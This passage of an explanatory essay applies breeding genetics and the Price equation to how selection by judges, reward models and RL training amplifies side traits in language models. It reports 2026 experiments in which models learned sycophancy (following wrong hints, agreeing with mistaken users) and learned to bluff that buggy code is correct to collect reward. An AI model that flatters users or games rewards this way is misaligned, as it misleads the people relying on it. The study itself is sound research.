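The threshold for an unsupported claim is 1.28 above the candidates' mean but only 0.75 above the mean of the chosen drafts. The chosen drafts also vary slightly less, with a standard deviation of 0.97, so the threshold is 0.78 standard deviations above their mean. About 22% of a bell curve lies beyond that point, so the editor's choice has more than doubled the share of articles with an unsupported claim.

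A correlation of 0.3 is weak. Convincingness accounts for only 9% of the variance in the tendency to overstate, and a typical batch of 16 drafts contains one or two with an unsupported claim, so an editor who read every batch carefully might never notice a pattern. Much of the increase occurs with only a few drafts to choose from. The share of chosen drafts with an unsupported claim is already 13% when the editor picks from two and 16% from four, and it reaches 29% from 100.

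### What reaches the next generation

The figure of 0.53 describes what the magazine prints. A breeder cares about the next generation, and the correlation between two traits in the parents can be a misleading guide to it. Lecture slides from the University of Washington (2023) give an example in which a breeder selects on a trait with heritability 0.5. The chosen parents are 10 units above average in that trait and 5 units above average in a second trait, which has heritability 0.3. The offspring should gain 0.5 × 10 = 5 units in the selected trait. Their change in the second trait could be positive, negative or zero, so it can't be predicted by the same calculation, which would give 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 units.

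The traits may go together for reasons that the parents cannot pass on. Sheep on good pasture grow both larger and woollier, but their lambs do not inherit the pasture. The relevant correlation is the one between breeding values, which are the parts of each trait that parents transmit. Breeders call it the genetic correlation, r_g. The correlated response in trait Y when a breeder selects on trait X follows in three steps:

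- The chosen parents' breeding values for X are i·h_X standard deviations above average, where i is the selection intensity and h_X is the square root of the heritability of X.
- Their breeding values for Y are r_g times as far above average, again in standard deviations.
- One standard deviation of breeding values for Y equals h_Y·σ_Y, where σ_Y is the standard deviation of the trait itself.

Multiplying these together gives the formula taught in a genetics course at the University of New England:

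correlated response = i · h_X · h_Y · r_g · σ_Y

The calculation for the 16 drafts is a special case. If the editor judges convincingness without error and the magazine prints the text unchanged, both values of h are 1, r_g is the correlation between the traits, and the shift is 1.77 × 0.3 standard deviations. If half the variance in the editor's scores is error, h_X falls to 0.71 and the shift to 0.37, provided that the errors are uncorrelated with overstatement. What a model learns from the editor's choices may not follow the correlation among the drafts.

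### Several traits at once

People seldom choose by one trait alone. In 1979 the evolutionary biologist Russell Lande extended the breeder's equation to any number of traits:

Δz = Gβ

Δz is the list of changes in the trait means, and G is a table of the variances and covariances of breeding values. β is a list of *selection gradients* and is unrelated to the β of RLHF. A trait's selection gradient is the change in an individual's relative success when that trait increases by one unit and the other measured traits stay the same.

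Suppose a farmer wants wool but slightly prefers small sheep because they eat less. With both traits measured in standard deviations, let the selection gradient be 0.5 for wool and −0.2 for size, and the correlation between the traits be 0.6 in the flock. The selection differential for size is the farmer's direct preference plus the indirect effect of selecting for wool: −0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = +0.1. The farmer therefore picks sheep that are larger than average, despite preferring small ones. Someone who inferred the farmer's preference from the size of the chosen sheep would wrongly conclude that the farmer likes large sheep.

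Suppose that pasture causes the whole correlation, so the covariance of breeding values is zero, and that the heritability of size is 0.4. Size in the next generation then changes by 0.4 × (−0.2) = −0.08. The lambs are smaller on average than the flock their parents were chosen from, although the chosen parents were bigger than that flock's average.

Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, shows that the selection term of the Price equation can always be rewritten as a table of covariances multiplied by a list of slopes, so the +0.1 follows from the definitions alone. But the −0.08 depends on assumptions about inheritance, and on the farmer not choosing by another trait that nobody measured. *Short-term Changes in the Mean* warns that such a trait can reverse the response, and that breeders generally have no sign of the problem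 before an experiment begins.

| Formula for the shift | What it describes | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| n·Cov(g, Uⁿ⁻¹) | Outputs chosen by best-of-n | Independent draws from one model, no ties |
| Cov(g, e^(βr))/Z | A model after RLHF with a KL penalty | Training reaches the ideal result |
| i·h_X·h_Y·r_g·σ_Y | Offspring, after selection on one trait | Straight-line inheritance, no selection on other related traits |
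| Gβ | Offspring, after selection on several traits | Straight-line inheritance, a measurement of every related trait under selection |

The formulas for AI outputs assume less about the shape of the data, but they describe only the outputs or an idealized model. The breeders' formulas also predict the traits of the offspring, but they rely on assumptions about inheritance that may not hold in a neural network.

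### Three routes to the same shift

A correlation between unsupported claims and the editor's choices does not explain why the two go together. Suppose an editor's score for a draft is the sum of the draft's real quality, a bonus for the trait itself, and an error. The covariance between the trait and the score is then the sum of the trait's covariances with these three terms, and selection acts on the total.

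The judge may like the trait itself. Some editors enjoy a striking figure whether or not it has a source. For sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues suggest that a labeller may favour a reply because it is supportive or saves the user embarrassment, even if the labeller doesn't share the user's belief.

The trait may also accompany real quality. Detailed drafts make a better case for the tram line, but they also contain more figures, a few of them unsupported. An editor who judged quality perfectly and had no liking for bold figures would still end up with more unsupported claims.

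The trait may instead accompany the judge's errors. An editor who takes an invented statistic for a sign of careful research will overrate the draft. A labeller who shares a user's misconception will mark the reply that repeats it as correct. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this makes models more sycophantic when the person who wrote the request also labels the replies, since that person holds the belief expressed in it. They have not tested this, but it should be possible to do so by giving the same replies to a second group of labellers.

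Whether a better judge would reduce the side effect depends on the route. Half the variance in the unreliable editor's scores is due to error. If a trait has a correlation of 0.3 with real quality and none with the errors, the editor's top pick from 16 drafts has 0.37 standard deviations more of the trait than the average draft. A perfect judge would raise this to 0.53, so improving the judge makes the side effect worse. If the trait is instead correlated at 0.3 with the errors and not with quality, the editor produces the same shift of 0.37, but a perfect judge would eliminate it.

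A panel of judges can be more accurate than each of its members and still amplify an unwanted trait more than any one of them would. Suppose that three editors all overrate drafts with the trait to the same degree, and that their errors are otherwise independent. Averaging their scores removes much of the independent error but none of the shared bias, so the shift toward the trait grows from 0.37 to 0.45.

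A record of choices alone is not enough to distinguish the three routes, because all three produce the same covariance. Selection gradients help to show whether the judge likes the trait itself or the trait is linked to quality, but only if quality is measured independently of the judge's opinion, for example by checking the facts in each draft.

### Wanted traits can fall

The same arithmetic works against traits that people value, as dairy farmers know. Milk yield and the percentage of fat in the milk have a genetic correlation of −0.3, according to *genetic correlation* (2015) from Ireland's cattle breeding federation, ICBF. When a bull's daughters give a lot of milk, that milk is therefore often low in fat. If the heritabilities were 0.3 for yield and 0.5 for fat percentage, breeding from the top quarter of animals by yield would lower the fat percentage by about 0.15 standard deviations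 per generation.

Suppose that half the model's drafts for the magazine mention a serious drawback of the tram line, and that the tendency to mention one has a correlation of −0.3 with convincingness. If the editor picks the most convincing of 16 drafts each time, the share that mention a drawback falls to 29%. The editor might sincerely want balanced articles and still print a smaller share of them than the model writes. This loss is harder to catch than an increase in false claims, because a reader can check a claim on the page but has to know the subject to notice a missing drawback.

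### No variation, no shift

The less a trait varies, the less selection can change it. For a trait that an output either has or lacks, Shapira and colleagues write the shift under RLHF as:

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)/Z

Here p is the share of the base model's outputs with the trait, and m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^(βr) among outputs with and without it. The factor p(1 − p) is the variance of the trait, which peaks at 0.25 when half the outputs have the trait and shrinks to zero as p approaches 0 or 1. A model that almost always gives the right answer, whatever the user believes, therefore has little sycophancy for optimization to amplify, even if the reward model scores flattery higher.

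A small shift in percentage points can be a large proportional increase. If only 1% of drafts contained an unsupported claim and the correlation were still 0.3, the best of 16 would contain one about 3% of the time, a rise of two percentage points that triples the rate.

The rarity of a trait also limits how far best-of-n can raise it. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that best-of-n can return only outputs that the base model produced, so its ability to find a rare exploit depends on how often the model produces one and on the number of draws. Even if a judge always preferred drafts with a certain fault, such a draft could win only if it was among the candidates. A fault that occurs in one draft out of ten appears in 81% of batches of 16, while one that occurs in one draft out of a thousand appears in 1.6%.

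### Stronger selection can reverse the direction

A trait that becomes more common under weak selection can become less common under stronger selection, so checking only a small amount of selection can mislead. Shapira and colleagues give an example. To illustrate it with numbers, suppose half the drafts are assertive and all score 1. The other half are cautious, and most of these are dull and score 0, but one in 20 is superb and scores 3. The average score is 1 for assertive drafts and only 0.15 for cautious ones, so weak optimization favours assertiveness. With β = 1, RLHF raises the share of assertive drafts from 50% to 58%. With β = 2, the share falls to 26%, because the few superb drafts now have such a large weight, e^(βr), that they outweigh all the others combined.

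Best-of-n selection shows the same reversal as the number of drafts grows. With four drafts, the winner is assertive 85% of the time, because a superb cautious draft is rarely among them. That share falls to 67% with 16 drafts and 8% with 100.

Anyone who dislikes assertive articles would welcome this reversal, but a similar one could just as easily make a harmful trait more common. Suppose the cautious half of the drafts instead had a hidden fault, with most of the faulty drafts scoring poorly and a few scoring very highly. A developer who tested best-of-4 would find that selection reduced the fault from 50% to 15% of outputs, but best-of-100 would raise it to 92%.

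How often replies with a trait win also doesn't determine whether the trait becomes more common, even under weak optimization. Suppose that nine tenths of flattering replies beat a correction 60% of the time, while the remaining tenth are so crude that they win only 2% of the time. Flattery wins 54% of these comparisons overall. A reward model fitted in the usual way must give the crude replies a very low score to match their win rate, which pulls the average score for flattering replies slightly below that for corrections. Light training on that reward would make flattery a little rarer.

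*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) proves that the direction of change is guaranteed under a stronger condition. If outputs with higher scores are always at least as likely to have the trait as outputs with lower scores, increasing n in best-of-n never makes the trait rarer. If the chance of the trait never rises with the score, increasing n never makes the trait more common. The example of 16 drafts meets the first condition, because with two bell curves and a positive correlation, a more convincing draft is always more likely to overstate. The assertive drafts violate it, because they are in the middle of the ranking and absent from the top. To find out which case applies, a developer has to look at the highest-scoring outputs, which are rare in any small sample.

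## Tests of this account on language models

The Price equation is true by definition, so a measurement that disagrees with it must contain a mistake or rest on too few samples. Researchers can, however, test the forecast that a trait that correlates with high scores among a model's outputs before training should become more common when developers train on those scores. The 2026 experiments include both results that the equation guarantees and results that could have turned out differently.

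### A trait that earns nothing

Soubki and colleagues began with a simulation small enough to calculate exactly. It has 512 prompts with 16 possible answers each, and the "model" is a table of 8,192 probabilities. Each answer has a hidden quality, and better answers are more likely to earn a reward. Some answers also have a trait that does not affect the reward. The researchers could make this trait more common among good answers, more common among bad ones, or unrelated to quality.

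They trained the table with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning. The model answered each prompt eight times, and training made the answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Over 2,000 rounds, the trait became more common where it tended to appear in good answers and less common where it tended to appear in bad ones, although the reward was the same in every case.

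The running total of the Price equation's selection terms matched the trait's path exactly. It must do so when every probability is known, so the match only confirms that the program works. For a real language model, researchers have to estimate the covariance from samples, and the simulation suggests how many they need. With 64 or more sampled answers per training step, the estimated share of answers with the trait ended within about half a percentage point of the true share, but with fewer samples the error reached 2.4 points.

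### Learning to follow wrong hints

The next test used Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small language model with half a billion parameters. It answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions, such as (36 + 22) × 6 with four options. Each prompt included a hint, for example that another person had suggested D. A correct answer earned a reward whether or not it agreed with the hint. The hints were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the condition, and one further condition had no hints. Soubki and colleagues trained three models in each condition, for 100 steps of 16 questions each.

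To measure sycophancy, they asked each model 512 other questions in two versions, each with a different wrong hint. The score is how often the model chose a particular wrong option when the hint pointed to it, minus how often it chose that option when the hint pointed elsewhere. A model that ignores hints scores 0, and one that always copies them scores 1.

Models whose training hints were right at least half the time came to follow almost every wrong hint. In the other conditions, including the one without hints, changing the hint had almost no effect by the end of training.

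The Price estimate closely matched these changes. For each training step, the researchers used sampled answers to estimate the covariance between the weights and following the hint. The total over 100 steps came within 0.033 of the directly measured change in every condition, averaged over the three models. But this calculation requires the updated model, and anyone who has that model can measure its sycophancy directly. Soubki and colleagues describe the method as accounting rather than forecasting.

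The direction of the change is more informative, because one can predict it before training starts. If the model cannot do the arithmetic and has to guess, the accuracy of the hints determines whether copying them works better than guessing.

| Accuracy of hints in training | Chance of reward for copying the hint | Chance of reward for picking another option | Effect of wrong hints after training |
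|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 30% | Almost none |
| 25% | 25% | 25% | Almost none |
| 50% | 50% | 17% | Model follows nearly all |
| 75% | 75% | 8% | Model follows nearly all |
| 90% | 90% | 3% | Model follows nearly all |

This simple forecast was right in four of the five conditions. When only 10% of hints were right, a guesser could have gained slightly by avoiding the suggested option, but the trained models more or less ignored the hints. A model that could already solve nearly every problem would have little reason to copy even fairly good hints.

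The answer checker made no errors and gave no credit for agreement itself. Sycophancy still grew because answers that agreed with the hint were more often correct in training, so a more accurate judge would not have prevented it.

The result also exposes a gap in the theory. Every hint in the 512 test questions was wrong, so copying could never have earned a reward on them. The formulas for best-of-n and RLHF, applied to those questions alone, would have predicted less copying. The models copied anyway because they had learned a general habit of it on other questions. Forecasting therefore requires knowing which prompts were used in training and how far a change learned on them carries over to different ones.

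### Features inside the network

A trait can also be a property of the network's internal activity. At each layer, a language model represents each token as a list of numbers, 2,048 in the model that Soubki and colleagues used for this test. A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that learns to rebuild each list from a few entries in a large dictionary of patterns. Each pattern is called a *feature*, and its activation is how strongly it is present. In the Qwen team's report *Qwen-Scope* (2026), for example, a model answering an English prompt switched to Chinese. The team found a feature for Chinese text that was highly active in the answer, and the switching stopped when they suppressed that feature.

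Soubki and colleagues applied one of the Qwen team's autoencoders, with 32,768 features, to a model with two billion parameters. They trained the model by GRPO on GSM8K, a set of math word problems for schoolchildren, and rewarded only correct final answers. Before training, they calculated the correlation between each feature's peak activation in an answer and whether the answer was correct. They then tracked the five features with the most positive correlations, the five with the most negative, and five controls with correlations near zero. On a second set of questions, the correlations were 0.22 to 0.25 for the positive group and −0.34 to −0.37 for the negative group.

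The researchers measured the features at one layer and trained only the layers after it, so a given answer produced the same activations throughout training and the transmission term was zero. Over 20 training steps, the share of correct answers in the training batches rose from about 16% to 63%. The positive features generally became more active and the negative ones less active, mostly within the first five steps. The controls stayed near their starting levels overall.

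For the ten features outside the control group, the Price estimates of each step's change had a correlation of 0.98 with direct measurements from separate samples. The slope was 1.02, where 1 would mean the estimates were the right size on average. Because the quantity being estimated has to match the one measured directly, these results show only that about 500 samples per step are enough to estimate it.

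When Soubki and colleagues repeated the experiment and trained every layer, the transmission term was no longer zero. Over the first three steps, nine of the ten features moved in the direction of their initial correlation in all three runs. The tenth was correlated with correct answers but became less active in every run. Selection raised its average activation by about 0.10, but transmission lowered it by about 0.15, because the same answers came to activate the feature less. Measuring the feature only before and after training would have shown a small fall and missed these two opposing effects, which the Price equation separates.

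Getting nine out of ten right is a good record for a forecast made from the starting model. However, these features had the most extreme correlations in the dictionary, and a typical trait would be harder to predict. One control feature fell by 0.12 in one run, a larger change than one positive feature's rise, but it hardly moved in the other two runs. Soubki and colleagues did not use the initial correlations to predict how far each feature would move. They also didn't need to identify what the 15 features represent, so the experiment doesn't show whether any of them corresponds to behaviour a user would notice or mind.

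### Reward models that favour agreement

An answer checker does not represent human tastes well. Shapira and colleagues came closer to human selection by testing three public reward models trained on people's preferences. Their prompts came from a published test of sycophancy. In some, the user adds a mistaken guess to a factual question ("I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure"). In others, the user challenges the model's first answer and asks whether it is sure.

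For each prompt, researchers sampled 128 replies from a language model, instructing it to support the user's view in 64 of them and to put accuracy first in the other 64. Three reward models then scored the replies. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the replies meant to support the user's view received the higher average score. The share was similar for all three reward models, although the largest had more than 15 times as many parameters as the smallest.

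If the previous section's account is right, selection should increase sycophancy on prompts where the reward model favours agreement and reduce it on the rest. Shapira and colleagues tested this with best-of-n sampling on a different language model, which they did not instruct to agree with or correct the user. As n grew, the chosen reply agreed with the user more often on prompts where the reward model favoured agreement and less often where it favoured correction.

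The same reward model measured the tilt and chose the winners, so some relationship was to be expected. The forecast could still have failed if replies written on request had poorly predicted what another model would write unprompted, or if a few exceptional replies had reversed the effect at larger n, as in the example of the assertive drafts. Neither problem was serious enough to change the overall direction.

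The figure of 30–40% is less certain than the direction of the effect. The instruction to support the user may have made replies warmer and more confident, and the reward models may have scored that style highly rather than the agreement. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and they did not control for length or sentiment. Some of the agreement was also harmless. One of their example prompts asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, and in one of their templates the user suggests the correct answer.

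They also compared the language model with a version trained with RLHF, which was more sycophantic across the full set of prompts. This is weaker evidence for their account because it comes from a single pair of models, and the reward used in that training may not have had the same bias as the reward models they tested.

### When the judge follows a rubric

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta ran an independent test that extended to training (*From Preference Data to Personalization*, 2026). Their judge was a language model that scored replies against a written rubric for a value such as supportiveness or empathy. From about 3,600 values, they picked 20 because these made the judge favour sycophantic replies. For each of the 20, they trained one copy of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on a rubric that emphasized the value and another on a rubric that emphasized its opposite. They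 counted how often each model agreed with a user's claim that it should have corrected or qualified.

After 1,000 steps of GRPO, the model trained to emphasize the value was more sycophantic than the model trained with the opposite rubric for all 20 values. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the emphasized rubrics and 36.9% with the opposite ones. This gap had grown steadily from 0.3 percentage points at step 10. For 20 values picked at random, the model trained to emphasize the value was more sycophantic in some cases and less in others, as expected if the direction depends on how each rubric's scores relate to agreement.

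An average gap of three points is small for values chosen to produce a large one, and it comes from a comparison with an opposite rubric. Compared with the neutral judge's model, which had a rate of 37.9%, emphasizing a value added only two points. But in the hint experiment, sycophancy rose almost to the top of the scale. Copying a hint there was an easy way to earn the entire reward, whereas a reply to an ordinary request can probably please a judge in many other ways.

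The judge selected for some of this sycophancy directly, not as a side effect of selecting for another trait. The language model that wrote the rubrics had no instructions about sycophancy, but under its rubric for social harmony, the judge was to reward replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

### Forecasting a whole training run

A correlation measured before training may not last. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) tried to predict where training would end, using a reward that could teach a model to bluff. In one version, the model has to say whether a short program is correct. If it says "buggy", it must give an input on which the program fails, and it earns a reward r only if the input works. If it says "correct", it earns a smaller reward b without any check, so it can bluff by calling a buggy program correct and still earn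 b.

If a fraction p of the starting model's attempts to expose a bug succeed, an honest attempt earns p·r on average. The simplest forecast is that honesty survives when p·r is greater than b. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this in seven conditions, including logic puzzles, two models that judged code, and mathematics problems with a reward for answering "I don't know". No run with p·r/b above 1 ended in collapse, which they defined as honest answers on 20% or less of the relevant items. Honesty also survived in some runs with a ratio slightly below 1, because training improved the model's honest attempts until they earned more than bluffing.

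They used a more detailed model of this process to predict the results of one set of runs before they finished. At a ratio of 0.92, the model predicted a 4–13% chance that each of three runs would end mostly honest, and none did. This alone is weak evidence for the model, since it shows only that an unlikely event did not happen. But the model also predicted that these runs would stay more honest than runs in which honest answers earned a random reward with the same starting average. The three runs ended 20–47% honest, compared with 0.2% or less for the random-reward runs.

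Training on one kind of item also changed behavior on another, as in the hint experiment. At a ratio of 1.25, one of the code models at first became much less honest, although honest attempts earned more reward than bluffs. Training also rewarded it for calling correct programs correct, which made it more likely to call buggy ones correct too. After ten steps it identified 26% of buggy programs. When the researchers removed the correct programs from training, it identified 92%, but by step 30 it was calling every correct program buggy. The researchers ran each version only once.

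The experiment rewarded bluffing directly, so it does not show one trait accompanying another. But it does show that forecasting a correlated trait would require knowing more than the initial covariance. The forecast would also need to account for how the payoffs change as the model improves and how strongly training on one kind of prompt affects responses to others.

### Small models and automatic judges

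The language models in these experiments had at most about eight billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models. Amplification could be weaker or stronger in larger models. A stronger model makes fewer errors for selection to amplify, but it may also be better at finding whatever else a judge rewards.

Answer checkers, reward models and a language model with a rubric, rather than people, selected all the outputs. The reward models learned from human choices, but they may also score outputs higher for traits that no labeller preferred. In a direct test, people would choose among a model's outputs, and researchers would use those choices to predict which other traits will shift, then train the model on the choices and measure the result.

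## Where the links between traits come from

A forecast made from a correlation will fail if the correlation changes, and how easily it changes depends on its cause. In animals, two traits can be genetically correlated because one gene affects both, or because parents tend to pass on separate genes for the two traits together. Many side effects of breeding also fit the idea that growth, milk production, fertility and health compete for the same energy. Each of these explanations has a rough counterpart in language models, but the evidence for those counterparts is much weaker.

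### One gene or two neighbours

*Pleiotropy* means that one gene affects two or more traits. If a gene variant gives chickens a larger appetite, for example, the birds that carry it may grow faster and fatter. A breeder who selects for growth makes the variant more common, and the flock gets fatter. Rauw, Kanis and colleagues expect such effects to be common in *Undesirable side effects of selection for high production efficiency in farm animals* (1998). A trait like growth depends on many chemical processes, and a gene that changes one of them is likely to influence other traits too.

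*Linkage* means that two genes lie close together on a chromosome, so parents usually pass on their variants as a pair. Suppose that in one flock a variant for fast growth mostly sits beside a variant for weak legs. Neither gene affects the other trait, but selection for growth still spreads weak legs. This link fades, because paired chromosomes exchange segments when an animal makes eggs or sperm. If the chance of separating the two variants is c per generation, random mating shrinks an association of initial size D₀ over t generations to:

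D = D₀(1 − c)ᵗ

For genes on different chromosomes, the recombination rate c is 1/2, so any association between them halves every generation and falls to about a thousandth of its original strength after ten. For genes close together on the same chromosome, with c = 0.01, the association takes 69 generations to halve.

A pleiotropic link, by contrast, lasts as long as the population contains more than one variant of the gene. Selection also creates temporary links. According to *Short-term Changes in the Mean*, a single generation of selection produces associations between genes even if no variant becomes more common, and a trait's mean can keep changing under random mating while those associations decay. A breeder can find out which kind of link a flock has by crossing two lines that differ in both traits and breeding from the offspring for a few generations. If the traits stop occurring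 together in the descendants, different genes control them.

Competition for energy can make a gene pleiotropic. An animal that eats more has more energy for both muscle and eggs, so differences in appetite tend to produce a positive correlation between the two. If all the animals eat the same amount, energy used for muscle is unavailable for eggs, and the correlation is negative. Rauw and colleagues, who trace this idea to the geneticist J. M. Rendel in 1963, expect selection to draw resources first from traits outside the breeding goal, such as the ability to fight infection. They add that the theory still needs quantitative tests.

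### Chickens and cows

Dutch meat chickens grew 21 g a day in 1965 and 45 g a day in 1996. To see what else had changed, Havenstein and colleagues compared a commercial strain from 1991 with descendants of an unselected 1957 flock, in an experiment that Rauw and colleagues summarize. By 42 days, 9.7% of the modern birds had died, compared with 2.2% of the older type. A growth defect of the leg bone affected 47.5% of the modern birds and 1.2% of the others. However, the two strains came from different populations, so selection for growth may not fully explain these differences.

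Other researchers avoided this problem by splitting one population into a line selected for high body weight and a line selected for low. Among the heavy hens, 17.1% of eggs were defective, for example with two yolks or no shell, compared with 2.4% among the light hens. The lines also differed in appetite. When researchers force-fed chicks on their first day, the light line could take in 150% more than it ate by choice, but the heavy line could take no more, apparently because those chicks were already eating as much as they could hold. When two selected lines differ, researchers can't tell from that difference which one changed, so a comparison with unselected birds is more informative. In one such comparison, 72.1% of turkeys selected for weight died after exposure to the bacterium *Pasteurella multocida*, compared with 43.6% of unselected turkeys.

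Dairy farmers have selected mainly for milk, and high-yielding cows tend to take longer to conceive again after calving. Rauw and colleagues list five estimates of the genetic correlation between first-lactation yield and this delay, ranging from 0.37 to 0.68. Selection experiments disagree about how large the effect is:

| Cows | Observations | Milk yield, selected and unselected (kg) | Days from calving to conception, selected and unselected |
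|---|---|---|---|
| Holsteins, 20 years of selection | 20 | 10,814 and 6,912 | 217 and 74 |
| Jerseys, 17 years | 1,056 | 6,594 and 5,528 | 110 and 99 |
| Holsteins, 16 years | 625 | 9,100 and 6,883 | No significant difference in trend |

The 143-day gap is based on only 20 observations. The two larger experiments suggest a modest negative effect or no detectable one.

High milk yield plausibly reduces fertility because a high-yielding cow in early lactation puts more energy into milk than she gets from her feed and draws the rest from body fat. One study found that cows first ovulated about ten days after this energy deficit peaked. But farmers also contribute to the correlation between high yield and low fertility when they wait longer to inseminate a good milker, or give her more chances to conceive before culling her. High yield generally went with more udder infections and leg problems,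 but with fewer ovarian cysts.

A farmer who compares cows in the same barn may see no link between yield and fertility even if a strong genetic one exists. The observed correlation between two traits is:

r_p = h₁h₂r_g + e₁e₂r_e

Here r_g is the genetic correlation, r_e is the correlation due to environment, h₁² and h₂² are the heritabilities, and each e² is 1 − h². Suppose milk yield and fertility each have a heritability of 0.25, and their genetic correlation is −0.5. The genetic part is 0.25 × (−0.5) = −0.125. Good feed improves both traits, which makes the environmental correlation positive. If that correlation is 0.2, it contributes 0.75 × 0.2 = +0.15. The two parts nearly cancel, so the farmer sees a correlation of about zero, but breeding from the cows that give the most milk would still reduce fertility.

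### The tame foxes

In 1959, the geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began the most famous experiment on traits that nobody selected. Dugatkin (2018), in *The silver fox domestication experiment*, writes that Belyaev wanted to study domestication as it happened, using foxes in place of wolves. He started with 30 males and 100 females from Soviet fur farms and bred from those least afraid when someone put a hand into their cage. By the usual account, ten generations produced foxes that craved human attention, some of them with the floppy ears, curled tails and white patches seen in many dogs. Belyaev concluded that selection for behaviour had altered bodily systems that also control the other traits.

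A popular explanation is pleiotropy in the neural crest, a group of embryonic cells that develop into pigment cells, hormone-producing cells in the adrenal glands, and facial bone and muscle. A gene that weakened these cells might make an animal calmer, paler and shorter in the muzzle. Johnsson, Henriksen and Wright (2021), in *The neural crest cell hypothesis*, reject this as a unified explanation of domestication.

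Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019), in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*, question whether the traits are linked at all. Belyaev's foxes descended from animals on Prince Edward Island in eastern Canada, where farmers had bred foxes since the 1880s and had deliberately selected for white markings. In 1928 the fur promoter Leo Frank supplied 65 pairs to start fur farming in Russia. White patches and floppy ears were already present in the population before Belyaev began selecting.

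A trait that appeared early could still be a correlated response, because selection can only work on variation that already exists. It matters more whether the trait became more common as the foxes became tamer. In data cited by Lord and colleagues, 12% of selected foxes had white patches and 9% had curled tails, compared with 1% of unselected foxes for each trait. Ears that were slow to stand up were about equally rare in the two groups, at 0.23% and 0.17%, so there is little evidence for the popular story that the foxes developed floppy ears as they became tamer.

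The differences in coat and tail could have arisen by chance, since gene frequencies drift in small populations. In a closed population equivalent to 50 randomly mating animals, a gene variant with a starting frequency of 10% will typically move up or down by about nine percentage points in ten generations without any selection. With 500 animals, it will move by about three. Later genetic work somewhat weakens the case for drift. The geneticist Rando told the University of Illinois that the foxes at Novosibirsk, where the experiment takes place, are among the most genetically diverse captive populations, probably because of careful breeding plans.

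The most direct test of a link between tameness and white patches is whether the tamer individuals within the selected population tend to have the patches. The Price equation uses this association, but Lord and colleagues found no data on it for the foxes. For rats selected for tameness, they report that gene mapping showed that white spotting and tameness are inherited separately, which counts against pleiotropy. *Exploring the Domestication Syndrome Hypothesis in Dogs* likewise found that a dog's pigmentation does not predict its level of cortisol, a stress hormone.

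Some of the other links may be real but have simpler explanations. Foxes raise their tails when they are excited, so a curled tail may reflect the animal's mood. The selected foxes also had a longer breeding season, which may be because calmer foxes are less stressed and chronic stress suppresses breeding in captive animals.

Wright and colleagues replied in *Defining the Domestication Syndrome* (2020). They accepted some of the points about the foxes' origins but called the criteria too restrictive for excluding features that nearly all domestic animals share, such as a smaller brain. Lord, Larson and Karlsson, in *Brain Size Does Not Rescue Domestication Syndrome*, answered that many of the comparisons behind this claim are invalid. One was between domestic horses and Przewalski's horses, which turned out to descend from early domestic horses.

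Others defend the experiment more directly. Kukekova (2012) notes that farm foxes mostly stayed fearful and aggressive through more than a century of captive breeding, so the friendly fox in the photograph was probably unusual. *The domestication of the larynx* points to the experiment with rats, in which selection for tameness also changed the animals' physiology and brain chemistry. Selection made the foxes tamer and probably changed some traits connected with stress, but it is still unsettled whether it also caused the white patches.

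Like a single line of foxes, a single model trained on chosen outputs can differ from an untrained one by chance. Repeating the training with different random seeds helps rule this out, and is much cheaper than breeding a second population of foxes.

### What links the traits of a draft

Traits in a language model's drafts may be correlated for reasons comparable to those in genetics. One possible source is the model's training text. Newspaper columns that argue hard for a new tram line may contain more loose statistics than engineers' reports do. A model trained to imitate both would then tend to produce persuasiveness and loose statistics together. Researchers could test this conjecture by training two small models on collections of text that differ only in how often the two traits occur together, and then comparing the models' drafts.

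If the conjecture is right, the link resembles genetic linkage, because an argument can be convincing without a doubtful figure. Asking for an article in the style of an engineer's report might be enough to break the link. In breeding, mating gradually breaks such links by reshuffling the genes. Training on whole chosen drafts has no obvious counterpart to this reshuffling, so the links may last longer in models than in animals.

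An experimenter can also break the link between traits by changing one of them directly. Soubki and colleagues describe a 1982 study by Andersson on long-tailed widowbirds, whose males have tail feathers about half a metre long. Andersson cut feathers from some males and glued them onto others. The males with lengthened tails mated more successfully, so females responded to the tail itself and not only to traits that usually accompany it. An editor could do the same with drafts by adding a doubtful figure to some and deleting one from others, then asking judges to score both versions.

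Traits may also be linked because they depend on the same parts of the network, much as one gene can affect several traits (pleiotropy). In the experiments with hints and with buggy programs, training on one kind of prompt measurably changed behaviour on others, but the researchers did not identify the parts of the network responsible. Qwen's researchers showed that suppressing one feature stopped a model from switching into Chinese, so a single feature can control a visible trait. To demonstrate pleiotropy, someone would have to suppress one feature and find that two traits changed. It is still a guess that a shared feature makes drafts both more convincing and more careless with figures.

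Shared features may also be less permanent than shared genes, because training can change how a network represents a concept. This happened with one feature when Soubki and colleagues trained every layer.

Limited length is the cause that is easiest to reason about. Let X be the number of words a draft spends on the case for the tram line, Y the number it spends on drawbacks, and L = X + Y its total length. The variance of a sum gives:

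Cov(X, Y) = [Var(L) − Var(X) − Var(Y)]/2

Suppose that the number of words in favour (X) and the number about drawbacks (Y) each have a standard deviation of 40. If every draft must be exactly 400 words long, the variance of total length, Var(L), is zero and the correlation between X and Y is −1. An editor who picks the draft with the most words in favour out of 16 then gets 71 more of them than average and 71 fewer about drawbacks. If there is no limit and length varies with a standard deviation of 70 words, the covariance is (4,900 − 1,600 − 1,600)/2 = 850 and the correlation is 0.53. The same choice then brings 38 more words about drawbacks than average.

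The calculation follows the logic of Rendel's theory, with words in place of energy. The useful parts of a draft must trade off against each other if its length is fixed and it contains nothing else, but real drafts also contain introductions, quotations and padding that could shrink instead. To measure how strongly the useful parts compete, researchers could send the same request many times with a word limit and many times without one.

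### Why correlations have to be measured afresh

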